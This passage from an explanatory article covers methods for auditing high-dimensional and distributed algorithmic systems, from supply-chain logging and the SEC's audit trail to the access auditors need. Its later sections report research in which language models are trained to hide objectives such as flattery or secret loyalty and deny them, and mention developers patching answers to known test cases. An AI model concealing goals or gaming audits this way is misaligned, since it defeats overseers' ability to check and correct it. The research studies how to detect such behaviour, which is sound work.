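# Auditing high-dimensional and distributed algorithmic systems: methods, obstacles and the work of regulators

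## What auditing means, and what makes a system high-dimensional or distributed

An audit of an algorithmic system is a systematic check against a stated claim, a standard or a legal duty, meant to inform someone who can act on the result. These systems approve loans, sort job applications, choose what people see on social media and answer questions in ordinary language. Regulators, consultancies, academics, journalists and the firms that run the systems all carry out audits. The firm or body whose system is under review is called the auditee.

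Many of these systems are high-dimensional, meaning they have so many inputs, internal values or possible outputs that nobody can test every combination. Many are also distributed, meaning their training, data, components or use are spread across several places or organisations. An auditor can test only a small part of such a system's behaviour, and may find that no single firm can explain all of it.

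The word "audit" has no settled meaning in this field. In laws and policies it can mean a firm's assessment of itself or a rigorous independent review with access to the data, according to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. Specialists also differ over how much access an audit involves. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist and co-author of the 2026 book *Auditing AI*, describes audits as a way to study a system without direct access to its internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the audits it proposes for the most capable AI systems by deep access to non-public information. Both usages fit the definition in Metaxa's book, quoted in Diakopoulos's *Auditing AI Behavior* (2026): a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards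 that apply to an AI system.

### Audits and accountability

Accountability is broader than auditing. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relation between an actor, such as an official or an organisation, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a supervisory agency. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, which range from a fine to bad publicity. Some scholars consider reporting and debate sufficient, without consequences. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment. Openness alone is also insufficient, because a firm can publish documents about its model without any particular body having to read them or ask about them.

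An audit supplies information to this relation and leaves the rest to others. Bovens writes that public audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them, and that they depend on parliament to press the minister. Diakopoulos takes the same view of AI audits.

The case of SABRE, the booking system American Airlines developed in 1960, shows how auditors can gather evidence and a regulator can act on it. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were often missing from the search results travel agents saw, and they compiled data on the pattern. Metaxa told Penn Engineering that this was one of the earliest known AI audits. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had the power to punish American that its rivals lacked, opened an investigation in 1983. American's president more or less admitted to the board that the bias was the reason for building the system,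 and the board eventually banned what it called "display bias".

An auditee can also use a favourable result to promote itself. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a civil liberties organisation's test method. The legal actions against Clearview concerned where it had obtained its pictures of faces, which an accuracy test does not examine.

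### Who carries out an audit

Auditors conventionally classify audits by who conducts them. A company conducts a first-party audit of its own products, a customer or the customer's agent conducts a second-party audit, and an ostensibly independent body conducts a third-party audit. Raji and colleagues point out that these labels blur in practice, because a consultant hired by the auditee may count as a third party and still depend on the auditee for payment. It is more informative to ask who starts the audit, who pays for it and who can stop its publication.

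Internal auditors work for the organization they audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which they report directly to the board and can see any internal information they need. But *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that outsiders put little trust in internal auditors' findings. There are grounds for this suspicion. Raji and colleagues recount that Google dismissed researchers from its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models.

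A commissioned auditor comes from outside but works under a contract with the auditee. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for audits of this kind. The contract can give the auditor good access, but it can also let the auditee control what the public reads. Raji and colleagues mention the consultancy ORCAA's audit of the hiring-software firm HireVue, which led to conflicting public accounts of its findings.

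Regulators have legal powers instead of a contract. The UK's competition authority can require businesses to hand over data and code, according to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by four British regulators. The paper also describes how the Australian competition regulator inspected the algorithms of the travel site Trivago and found that the ranking favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over the cheapest offers. Regulators often lack staff and expertise. Raji and colleagues report that the US standards agency NIST regularly tested facial recognition products for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, and so overlooked very large gaps in misidentification.

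An outside project, the Algorithmic Justice League's *Gender Shades*, drew attention to those gaps. Uninvited auditors like these need no permission and choose their own questions. In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* set up 100 automated accounts to see what TikTok would recommend to them. Such work is not conventionally called auditing, but it meets the definition above when it checks a system methodically against a claim or a norm. Its weakness is limited access. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), internal teams typically have full access to a model, while outside researchers and users have only its inputs and outputs. More independent auditors therefore tend to have less access, and regulators are the main exception.

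### High dimension

The worked numbers here use an invented lender that scores loan applicants in 20 countries with one base model. The model takes 200 yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the applicant has held the same job for a year or whether they missed a payment in the past twelve months. Each national branch adjusts the base model to local conditions. A regulator wants to know whether the lender treats comparable applicants alike, and who is responsible if it does not.

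An applicant described by 200 yes-or-no inputs can have any of 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60, combinations of values. A computer testing a billion combinations per second would need about 5 × 10^43 years to test them all. Almost none of them describes a living person, since the world has only about eight billion people, but the auditor does not know in advance which combinations next year's applicants will have.

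How much the number of inputs matters depends on the rule inside the model. Suppose the score is a plain sum, in which each "yes" adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, and the lender reveals exact scores. An auditor can then work out the whole rule with 201 queries (a query is one input that the auditor sends, together with the model's answer). One query covers an applicant with 200 noes, and the other 200 cover applicants with a single yes each. But a machine-learning model can combine inputs, so that a missed payment counts heavily for someone who has recently moved house and hardly at all for anyone else. There are 19,900 pairs of inputs and 1,313,400 triples. If nothing limits how the inputs combine, the auditor would have to try all 2^200 possible inputs to rule out an exception. An auditor therefore has to assume something about the rule or settle for statistical statements about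 a sample.

An auditor who looks inside the model also faces a large number of values. A small neural network that passes 200 inputs through 1,000 intermediate units to a single score has 202,001 adjustable values, or parameters, and large language models have billions. An auditor could read all 202,001 and still not know which applicants the model turns down. The program code is even less useful because, as Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) explain in *Accountable Algorithms*, when a decision rule emerges from data, the source code reveals the learning method and not the rule.

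Systems that generate open-ended text also have a very large number of possible outputs. If a chatbot assembles its answers from a list of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 fragments. Judging the answers is a greater difficulty than their number, because someone has to decide whether a paragraph is correct, whereas a loan decision is yes or no. Before Metaxa's group could audit chatbots' answers about abortion law, it had to build a reference set of the rules across the United States, by procedure, week of pregnancy and exception. It then compared thousands of answers with that set.

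In a personalised feed, the input is a user's whole history of watching and clicking. A platform that fills ten places from 1,000 candidate posts can choose and order them in nearly 10^30 ways. Each video that an auditor's account watches adds to its history and may change what the platform shows it next, so the auditor cannot easily repeat a test with the same input.

### Four meanings of "distributed"

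A model can be trained at several sites at once. A site is one place or organisation that trains or uses a model, such as a hospital, a data centre or a national branch. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a language model with ten billion parameters, on machines across three continents contributed by 30 providers. An inspector at any one provider would have found only part of the computation.

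Privacy law may prevent hospitals from pooling patient records, and phone users may not want a company to collect what they type. In federated learning, each hospital or phone trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator, which merges them. Google began testing this in 2017 on Gboard, its keyboard for Android phones. An auditor who wants to know whether the training data represented everyone fairly therefore has no single dataset to examine.

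"Distributed" can also mean that a system's components come from several firms. Our lender might buy credit histories from one company and rent a language model from another to read payslips. The Argentine financial start-up Belo, which depended on Anthropic's model Claude, lost access to it without warning. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, report that this disrupted more than 60 accounts and that Belo's only recourse was an online form. They also note that it is unclear under the EU's AI Act how far a firm can modify a bought-in model before taking on legal obligations of its own.

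Finally, one system can be in use in many places and in different versions. A version is the model and settings that some users encounter at a given time. If each of the lender's 20 branches updates its model monthly, the lender runs 240 versions a year. Some models on phones retrain on each device with local data and then diverge, as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum observes, so the number of versions can approach the number of users. Firms also use the same kind of model for different jobs. Meta has said that its image classifiers may flag harmful content in one system and recommend posts in another. Even without such changes, results can vary by place. In the abortion-law audit, the chatbots' answers were about 78% accurate on average, but accuracy was much lower for states with more restrictions. It ranged from 44% for North Dakota to 99% for Vermont, so the national average would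 have misled a regulator in either state.

### Why regulators lose sight of the "who" and the "where"

In an early legal analysis, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016) traced some of the worst regulatory problems to four features of AI development. He called it discreet because it can go on with little visible infrastructure, and diffuse because the people working on one component may be far apart. He called it discrete because separate components may originate in different places and at different times without conscious coordination, and opaque because the inner workings of AI systems may be kept secret and resist reverse engineering.

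His illustration was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code that anyone can propose changes to. By April 2015 its contributors had made more than 18,000 modifications. On one day that month, nine people made nineteen of them, some from Switzerland, France, the United States and India, and others from undisclosed locations. None of them could know which products would later contain their work. A nuclear plant or chemical factory, by comparison, is in one place, with its staff on site, so regulators have had little trouble identifying who was creating a risk and where. A car has some 30,000 parts from many suppliers, but its makers and mechanics understand how the parts interact.

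Scherer thought regulation was still possible despite this. Courts had long ago worked out how to divide liability among the makers of car parts, and he expected companies and governments, rather than hobbyists, to dominate the field. That expectation has held for the largest models. Davis and colleagues describe a small number of providers whose models are built into millions of other systems. The term "discreet" now fits the many firms that build on those models better than the few that train them.

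### Where methods made for ledgers fail

Financial auditing is the obvious model for auditing algorithmic systems. An accountant starts from a complete ledger, samples entries and compares each with an invoice or bank statement. The accountant also tests controls, such as a rule that two people must sign every large payment, and has some reason to think that a control that worked in March still worked in April. The company must also hand over its records, and Metaxa stresses this difference from AI audits.

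The lender has records of the decisions its model has made, but not of the decisions it would make in other cases. Nobody knows whether a refusal was a mistake, because the refused applicant never had the chance to repay the loan.

Accountants also work to agreed standards. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum warns that without such standards an audit can offer advice but no assurance. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the same data when nobody has fixed the criterion beforehand. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending in the US criminal justice system. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same risk in each group.

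Auditors cannot realistically apply one criterion to all systems. Coglianese (2023), in *Regulating Machine Learning*, argues that the variety of algorithms matters more for regulation than their autonomy or opacity. The same family of techniques is used to detect tumours, flag card fraud and set prices. A single "algorithm" is often a suite of algorithms that firms revise over time, and its performance can shift when the incoming data change, even if the firm changes nothing. He concludes that no single agency could know enough about medicine, cars and financial markets to regulate every use. An auditor faces the same limit, since knowing how to test a credit score is little help in testing a cancer detector.

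The assumption that controls stay stable is the least likely to hold. Some firms retrain their models weekly or even daily, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum cautions that earlier performance figures may then no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues say a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Some findings last longer. Gomez and colleagues rate assurance about a model's behaviour as the quickest to decay, assurance about logging and access controls as slower, and assurance about who may approve or halt a release as the slowest. These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that auditors should give different findings different expiry dates.

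The institutions of financial auditing may transfer to AI better than its techniques. Companies already show confidential records to outside accountants under strict terms, and Brundage and colleagues see no reason why AI developers could not do the same. For techniques, aviation may be the closer precedent. Aviation auditors test evidence at the level where a fault would occur, so a possible failure of the whole aircraft calls for a test of the whole aircraft. AI auditing has little such testing so far. In a November 2024 literature search, Davis and colleagues started from 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits of AI systems beyond the model itself. Nearly two thirds of those 58 proposed a method instead of applying an existing one.

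## Recording who does what across firms, versions and sites

An auditor who wants to test a whole system first has to find out what its parts are and who is responsible for each. The firm that runs the system may not fully know. Brown (2023) explains in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that even AI systems a firm builds in-house often rely on a network of other parties, each responsible for some aspect of training and development. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that there is still little evidence on which organisations depend on which, so published research is of limited help. The auditor therefore has to compile an inventory, usually by questioning several firms. For the invented lender, it would cover the following.

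| Part of the system | What the auditor records |
|---|---|
| Base model | Its identifier, training data, training date and intended use |
| Local adjustments | What each of the 20 branches changed, when, and who approved it |
| Data suppliers | Which of the 200 inputs each supplier provides, and how it produces them |
| Rented components | Who runs the language model that reads payslips, and whether its supplier announces changes |
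| Cloud host | Where the model runs, who can alter it, and who holds the logs |
| Deploying firm | Which legal entity decides on the loan and answers to the applicant |
| Running experiments | Which applicants a trial version scores, and between which dates |
| Versions served | Which version each country used, from when until when |

The list grows quickly. With monthly updates in 20 branches, the lender runs 240 versions a year. If the supplier of the payslip reader also changes it four times a year, each time in the middle of a month, each change splits that month's version in two. Each branch then has 16 combinations a year, which makes 320 across the 20 branches. If each branch always runs a trial version beside the standard one, there are 640. The lender may not know about the supplier's changes, because the payslip reader runs on the supplier's machines.

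Each entry needs a start date and an end date, because a list of what is running today doesn't help with a complaint about a loan the lender refused last March.

### The inventory as a sampling frame

Statisticians call the list from which they draw a sample the sampling frame. Anything missing from the frame cannot enter the sample, however large the sample is.

Suppose the lender makes a million decisions a year, and its inventory omits trial versions that made 50,000 of them. In the listed versions, one group's approval rate is 2 percentage points lower than another's. In the unlisted versions, the gap is 20 points. If the same share of each group was handled by unlisted versions, the true overall gap is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9 points. If an auditor samples only from the inventory, the estimated gap will approach 2 points as the sample grows, and the audit will miss the 20-point gap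 in the unlisted versions.

The auditor can look for such omissions by comparing the inventory with records the firm keeps for other reasons. If the listed versions account for 950,000 decisions and the customer database holds a million applications, something unlisted decided the other 50,000. Invoices can reveal a supplier that nobody mentioned.

### The problem of many hands

A complete list of the firms involved does not settle which of them should answer for a bad decision. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible, which is known as the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, pointing out that organisations, not individuals, usually produce software and often build in components from elsewhere.

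Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that the problem has since changed. A vendor used to assemble the components into a finished product. Now a firm often calls on services that other companies continue to run and control, and data flows link the companies. Even a home thermostat may depend on a national weather service, which takes readings from thermometers that belong to others. The companies in such a chain need not have decided to work together, and each may know little about companies only one or two steps away. The paper calls this limit the "accountability horizon". For example, some exam-monitoring software sold to universities repackages Amazon's facial recognition. A university that wants to know why the software failed to recognise a student has a contract with the software company and may never have dealt with Amazon.

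Cobbe and her co-authors add that the companies in a chain and the data flows between them change constantly, and that the chains increasingly run through a few large providers. These providers serve millions of customers, and smaller customers have to accept standard contracts. Data can also flow back up the chain, because providers use data from their customers' applications to develop their services. Data about the lender's applicants might therefore end up in its supplier's training data.

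*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, returns to the four barriers to accountability she identified in 1996. These are the problem of many hands, the habit of excusing errors as inevitable "bugs", the habit of blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning its products while disclaiming liability for them. Machine learning makes it easier to excuse errors as inevitable, because every statistical model makes some mistakes. In the paper's example, a skin cancer detector has an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developer can describe any missed cancer as one of the expected errors, and might dismiss even a substantial fall in accuracy as a bug. That excuse is harder to sustain if the developer has had to record the expected accuracy before release and the results afterwards.

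The problem of many hands also arises inside a single firm. One team defines the task and chooses the data, another trains and compares models, and a third monitors the result. A bias can enter with the data and grow when developers select the "best" model by its average accuracy. Cooper and co-authors nevertheless regard tracing the harms of reused models as an "addressable technical challenge".

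That optimism is only partly justified. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may not reach the firm that uses a system. The supplier may keep it confidential for commercial reasons, the supplier may not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when components from different suppliers interact. A regulator who can compel disclosure can overcome the first obstacle, but nobody can disclose a risk they have not noticed. Suppose the lender's payslip reader records "no" under "regular income" whenever it cannot read a payslip, and the scoring model treats every "no" as proof that the applicant has no income. Both components work as their makers intended, but the lender turns down people whose payslips were badly scanned. Someone has to test the components together to find this problem.

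### Deciding who must answer

Legislators can assign duties by role before anything goes wrong. The EU's AI Act, for instance, gives different duties to the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it. A regulator can usually establish a firm's role more easily than prove which firm caused a particular error. Cooper and colleagues note that the accountable party need not be the one at fault, and may instead be whoever has the money to pay, the ability to explain or a senior position. Roles become less clear when a firm modifies a model it has bought.

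*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm, without reducing the duties of the firm that uses the system. In the payslip case, the supplier knew how its reader handled illegible documents and the lender controlled how its model used the answer, so both would bear some responsibility. This is fairer than blaming whichever firm is closest to the applicant, but it requires evidence of all four factors.

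The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says companies that use AI remain responsible for protecting personal data even when the technology acts autonomously, as Hodge (2026) reported in October in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*. This gives the affected person a firm to complain to, although that firm may be unable to find out what went wrong at its supplier.

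According to a review of the Cobbe paper in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the problem of many hands has already prompted arguments for strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm without proof of fault, and for enterprise liability, under which the business as a whole is liable. Either could compensate an applicant without anyone finding the faulty component, but a regulator that wants to prevent the next error still has to find it.

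Contracts can help with that. The lender can reserve the right to audit its suppliers and require them to obtain the same right from their own suppliers. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company that processes personal data on another's behalf must already allow audits and bind its subcontractors to the same data protection duties. But the chain of audit rights ends at the first supplier that refuses, and a small customer has little power to insist. Belo, the Argentine start-up whose only recourse against Anthropic was an online form, had little chance of negotiating an inspection. Regulators with statutory powers can demand more, at least from suppliers in their own jurisdiction.

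### What a usable log must hold

The inventory describes the system, and the log records what it did in each case. To reconstruct one of the lender's decisions, an auditor needs at least five things:

- the time of the decision, in a standard common to all sites;
- the version, meaning an identifier for the exact combination of base model, local adjustment, settings and rented components;
- a reference to the input, so that the auditor can retrieve the 200 values the model received;
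- the output, including the score, the decision and any change that staff made to it;
- the responsible party, both for the decision and for each bought-in component.

The lender also has to keep the versions and inputs the log refers to. Without a copy of the old model, nobody can rerun the decision. The lender can't rely on asking the credit-history company for the applicant's file again, because the file may have changed. Yes-or-no values need little storage. Two hundred of them take up 25 bytes, so the inputs for a million applicants would fit in 25 megabytes. Scanned payslips would need far more.

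Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

If the law does not specify what a record must contain, the firm decides. *Accountability Capture* (2025), which surveyed organisations that use algorithms in areas such as hiring, purchasing and logistics, observes that somebody must understand a system in detail before deciding what to record about it. It predicts that organisations will fit future record-keeping requirements into their existing practices. This is a reason for regulators to specify the fields, since a log designed for billing or fixing crashes may contain every charge and response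 time but omit the version of the system in use.

Records from different sites must also have comparable timestamps. Suppose head office releases a new version at midnight Greenwich time, and a branch two hours ahead logs its decisions in local time without noting the time zone. An auditor who reads those entries as Greenwich time will attribute two hours of the old version's decisions to the new one.

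Auditors need a shared identifier to link different firms' records reliably, even if the firms' clocks agree perfectly. The lender and the supplier of its payslip reader each log the same payslip, but if they number their requests separately, an auditor may have to guess which entries belong together. To prevent this, the lender can give every application an identifier and send it with each request. The supplier then records that identifier beside its own. Models trained at several sites need similar records of who contributed each update. Auditors also need separate tests to confirm that the model version named in a log made the decision, because the log entry alone doesn't prove it.

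### The Consolidated Audit Trail

US securities regulators have built a shared log of this kind for a whole industry. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Trading was spread across many exchanges and brokers, and the authorities took nearly five months to publish their reconstruction. The Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a common audit trail on 26 May 2010, according to the timeline in its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*.

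Regulators already had several partial records. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), a consultation paper, explains why they were inadequate. One system contained only completed trades, not the orders that traders had changed or cancelled, so it was of little use against spoofing, in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them. Combining sources was slow and error-prone, because records can be linked only if they share "key fields". Where those fields were missing or too coarse, staff might have to match entries by hand.

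The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges declared the system fully implemented in July 2024, 14 years after the proposal.

Exchanges and brokers report when an order is created, sent to another firm, received there, changed, cancelled or traded. Each firm attaches its own identifier to the order. A central database links these identifiers in what the plan calls a "daisy chain" and gives the chain a single number. An investigator can then follow an order from one broker to a second broker and on to an exchange.

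Firms must report by 8 a.m. Eastern Time on the day after the trade. They hear about errors by noon, and regulators can see the raw data by 8 a.m. on the second day. Firms have until the third day to send corrections, and regulators receive the corrected and linked data by the sixth.

The SEC proposed new rules for the system in November 2026, including rules on clock synchronisation. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), firms would have to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, and clocks used only for manual orders and allocation reports within one second. They would have to check the clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the synchronisation logs for at least three years.

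Even with a tolerance of 50 milliseconds, timestamps can put events in the wrong sequence. Suppose one broker's clock is 50 milliseconds fast, another's is 50 milliseconds slow, and an order takes five milliseconds to travel from the first to the second. Their records will show the order arriving 95 milliseconds before it left. The chain of identifiers shows the true sequence.

The 2016 plan anticipated about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The SEC had estimated annual running costs of about $55.8 million, but the initial budget for 2025 was over $248 million. That is only about $1.60 per million events at the 2024 volume, and it excludes what firms spend preparing their reports. The budget for 2026 fell to about $156 million after the SEC relaxed the requirements for linking and storage. The relaxed requirements let the exchanges delete data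 after three years, and some options quotes after six months, which limits how far back an investigator can look.

Part of the difficulty was who controlled the spending. The exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body ran the system jointly. Brokers helped pay for it but had only a non-voting advisory committee. The processor also accepts data in several formats and has to convert it, which uses computing power and can cause problems for regulators later.

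Privacy was the other main objection. The original plan called for collecting customers' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. The SEC waived that requirement in 2020, extended the waiver to the names, addresses and birth years of American individuals in 2025, and made the removal of personal details permanent in January 2026. A broker now converts a customer's social security number into a coded value, from which the system generates a customer identifier. Regulators can follow one customer's trading across several brokers without knowing the person's name, which they have to request separately from the brokers. Critics were not fully reassured, and the head of the American Securities Association called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

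On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613, take direct control of the system and pay for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would still report much the same data. Randall puts the intended saving at more than $100 million a year. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, had called for the SEC to take over in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. The consultation runs until 25 January 2027, so the existing system remains in place for now.

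### What carries over to AI systems

The method of linking records carries over best to lending. A lender and its suppliers could pass an identifier along with each application, use the same names for the same fields and correct errors by fixed dates. They could also store applicants' names separately from the decision records. Agreeing on one format at the start would be cheaper than converting many later. The history of the audit trail also suggests that whoever controls the shared log should have a reason to limit its cost.

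Securities regulators knew whom to ask for records, because exchanges and brokers have to register with the SEC, which can demand their records by law. Many AI suppliers have no comparable relationship with the regulator of the firm that uses their product, and some are abroad. Securities orders are also easier to log because they have a standard form, with a security, a price and a quantity. Logging a chatbot's conversations means storing open-ended text that may be full of personal information.

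Removing personal details would harm an audit of the lender more than it harmed the audit trail. An investigator can detect spoofing using coded customer numbers, but an auditor looking for discrimination needs to know applicants' age, sex or region, or at least have someone trustworthy hold that information.

Securities firms also check one another. When one broker sends an order to another, both report it, so any discrepancy between their reports shows up. Some trading firms want to end part of this double reporting to save money. The lender and its suppliers could likewise both record the calls between them. But only the lender records its final decision on the loan, so an auditor would need a second source for it, such as the letter the applicant received.

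The largest difference is that a complete trail of orders contains most of the conduct a market regulator wants to examine, while a complete log of loan decisions does not show how the model would have treated other applicants. An auditor of the loan model therefore also has to run it on new cases.

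## How much access, data and computing power an auditor needs

To run the loan model on new cases, an auditor needs access to it, cases to send it, and computing power to analyse its answers. Debate has centred on access because firms resist granting it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured all three together in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* and found that their relative value depends on what the auditor is looking for. More queries help most when the auditor is estimating an average, such as a parity gap, which is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. Access matters more when the firm may be giving false answers.

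### The ladder of access

With black-box access, an auditor can choose inputs and see the outputs. White-box access opens up the whole model, including its weights (the values that training has adjusted) and its activations (the intermediate results it computes for each input). Anything in between is grey-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took these terms from software testing and added "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results. At the lender, the rungs would look like this:

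| Rung | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | "Approve" or "refuse" | Compare approval rates, or change one detail of an application and see whether the decision changes |
| Scores | A score of 0.62, say, where the cut-off is 0.60 | Measure effects too small to change a decision |
| Activations | The model's intermediate results for each applicant | Look for signs that the model infers an applicant's sex from other inputs, or that an answer does not belong to the input |
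| Weights | The complete model | Calculate which inputs are likely to cause errors, or retrain the model to see what else it can do |
| Training data and documents | Past loans, design decisions, internal tests | Trace a fault to its cause and find out what the lender knew |

The last row does not necessarily include the access in the rows above it, since a firm can hand over documents but withhold the model's weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and Casper, 2026) therefore treats model access, information and time separately. It proposes three levels for describing an evaluation: black-box access with minimal information (AL1), grey-box access with substantial information (AL2) and white-box access with comprehensive information (AL3). Levels like these would give evaluators and firms specific terms to negotiate over, whereas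 the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

Firms fear that giving auditors access will expose trade secrets and personal data and weaken their security. These fears have some basis even at lower levels of access. A competitor who saw exact scores could copy a plain-sum lending model with the same 201 queries an auditor would use. Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that people with only query access can extract a model's training data, train an imitation of the model or get around its safeguards. The weights are even more sensitive, because anyone who copies them has the whole model.

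Firms may also overstate the problem. Casper and colleagues say Google did not substantiate its claim, made while lobbying the EU in 2021, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code. To reduce the risk, they suggest letting auditors run any analysis on a model through an interface that prevents copying of the weights, or having them work in a secure room under legal restrictions. Brundage and colleagues would match the depth of access to the level of assurance an audit is meant to provide. They suggest showing some material only to part of the audit team, on the firm's premises, and that an AI system could summarise information too sensitive to share at all.

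### The dispute over black-box audits

As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside audits of the leading proprietary models had relied on black-box access and limited documentation. Casper and colleagues argued at the time that this was too little. Auditors cannot try every input, so they have to guess which ones matter and tend to miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. They also cannot examine components separately, so a harmful model behind a good output filter may look harmless. And a developer who knows the test cases can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

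Cen and Alur took a more favourable view the same year in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). They consider black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides evidence about the specific system, works for any type of model and shows how the system would behave in practice. The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. Researchers have since tested how much auditors gain from access beyond this minimum by planting faults in models and asking auditors to find them.

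In a 2025 experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with access to a language model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Later results are less one-sided. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 concerning habits, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was correct.

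With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tools raised this to between 52% and 58%. These tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts and queried the target in unusual ways, for instance by writing the first words of its reply. Tools that read or altered the activations did worse, but on the models easiest to audit they beat ordinary chat, with an average success rate of 46.9% against 40.2%. On the hardest models, even the best black-box tools gained little.

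These results do not settle how useful activations are, because the agent sometimes had useful evidence and failed to draw the right conclusion. A better investigator might do more with the same access. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), a language model trained to explain another model's activations matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three tasks that involved uncovering a secret. The best black-box tools in *AuditBench* need more access than a public chat window gives, because the firm has to let the auditor write part of the model's reply or feed it raw text.

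In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested models closer to the lender's. These had 25 inputs and predicted death or disability after a stroke, using records of real patients. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited each model three times, with a tool that could only run calculations and request predictions. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A conventional program found all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang had written it knowing what kinds of flaw to look for.

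Astra also received the weights of two neural networks without planted flaws. This barely improved its descriptions of how the networks worked, which reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, compared with 94.7% with queries alone.

Of the 1,089 problems Astra reported that a program could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because the sudden jumps in risk it had reported were real but small. Astra also had generous query access, since each prediction came as an exact score and it could request predictions for whole batches of patients at once. A lender that answered only "approve" or "refuse", for a limited number of applicants, would be harder to audit.

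### An experiment with all three resources

Goyal and colleagues varied access, data and computing power together. Their framework has seven steps:

1. Choose what the audit should find out, such as a model's parity gap.
2. Choose a measure of how well the auditor does, such as the average error of the estimate.
3. Design a probe, which is a small neural network that plays the part of the auditor. It receives what the auditor could see and learns from examples for which the researcher knows the right answer.
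4. Decide which resources to vary, and in what amounts.
5. Train and test the probe with every combination of those amounts.
6. Repeat this with different probe designs and keep the best result for each combination, so that a poor design does not make a resource look useless.
7. Draw lines joining the combinations that give equally good audits. If one line passes through both "much access, few queries" and "little access, many queries", the auditor can trade access for queries.

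Only a researcher with full access and known answers can carry out these steps, so they can be used to study audits but not to conduct them. The results are also lower limits on what an auditor can achieve, because a better method might do more with the same resources. Goyal and colleagues applied the framework to three tasks.

| | Estimating a parity gap | Detecting false answers | Detecting lies |
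|---|---|---|---|
| Systems audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Access | Decision, score, then three hidden layers | Decision, score, then three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, then six hidden layers |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
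| Computing power (size of probe) | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

A hidden layer is one stage of a neural network's calculation, and access to it means seeing the activations at that stage. The probe always received the layers nearest the output first.

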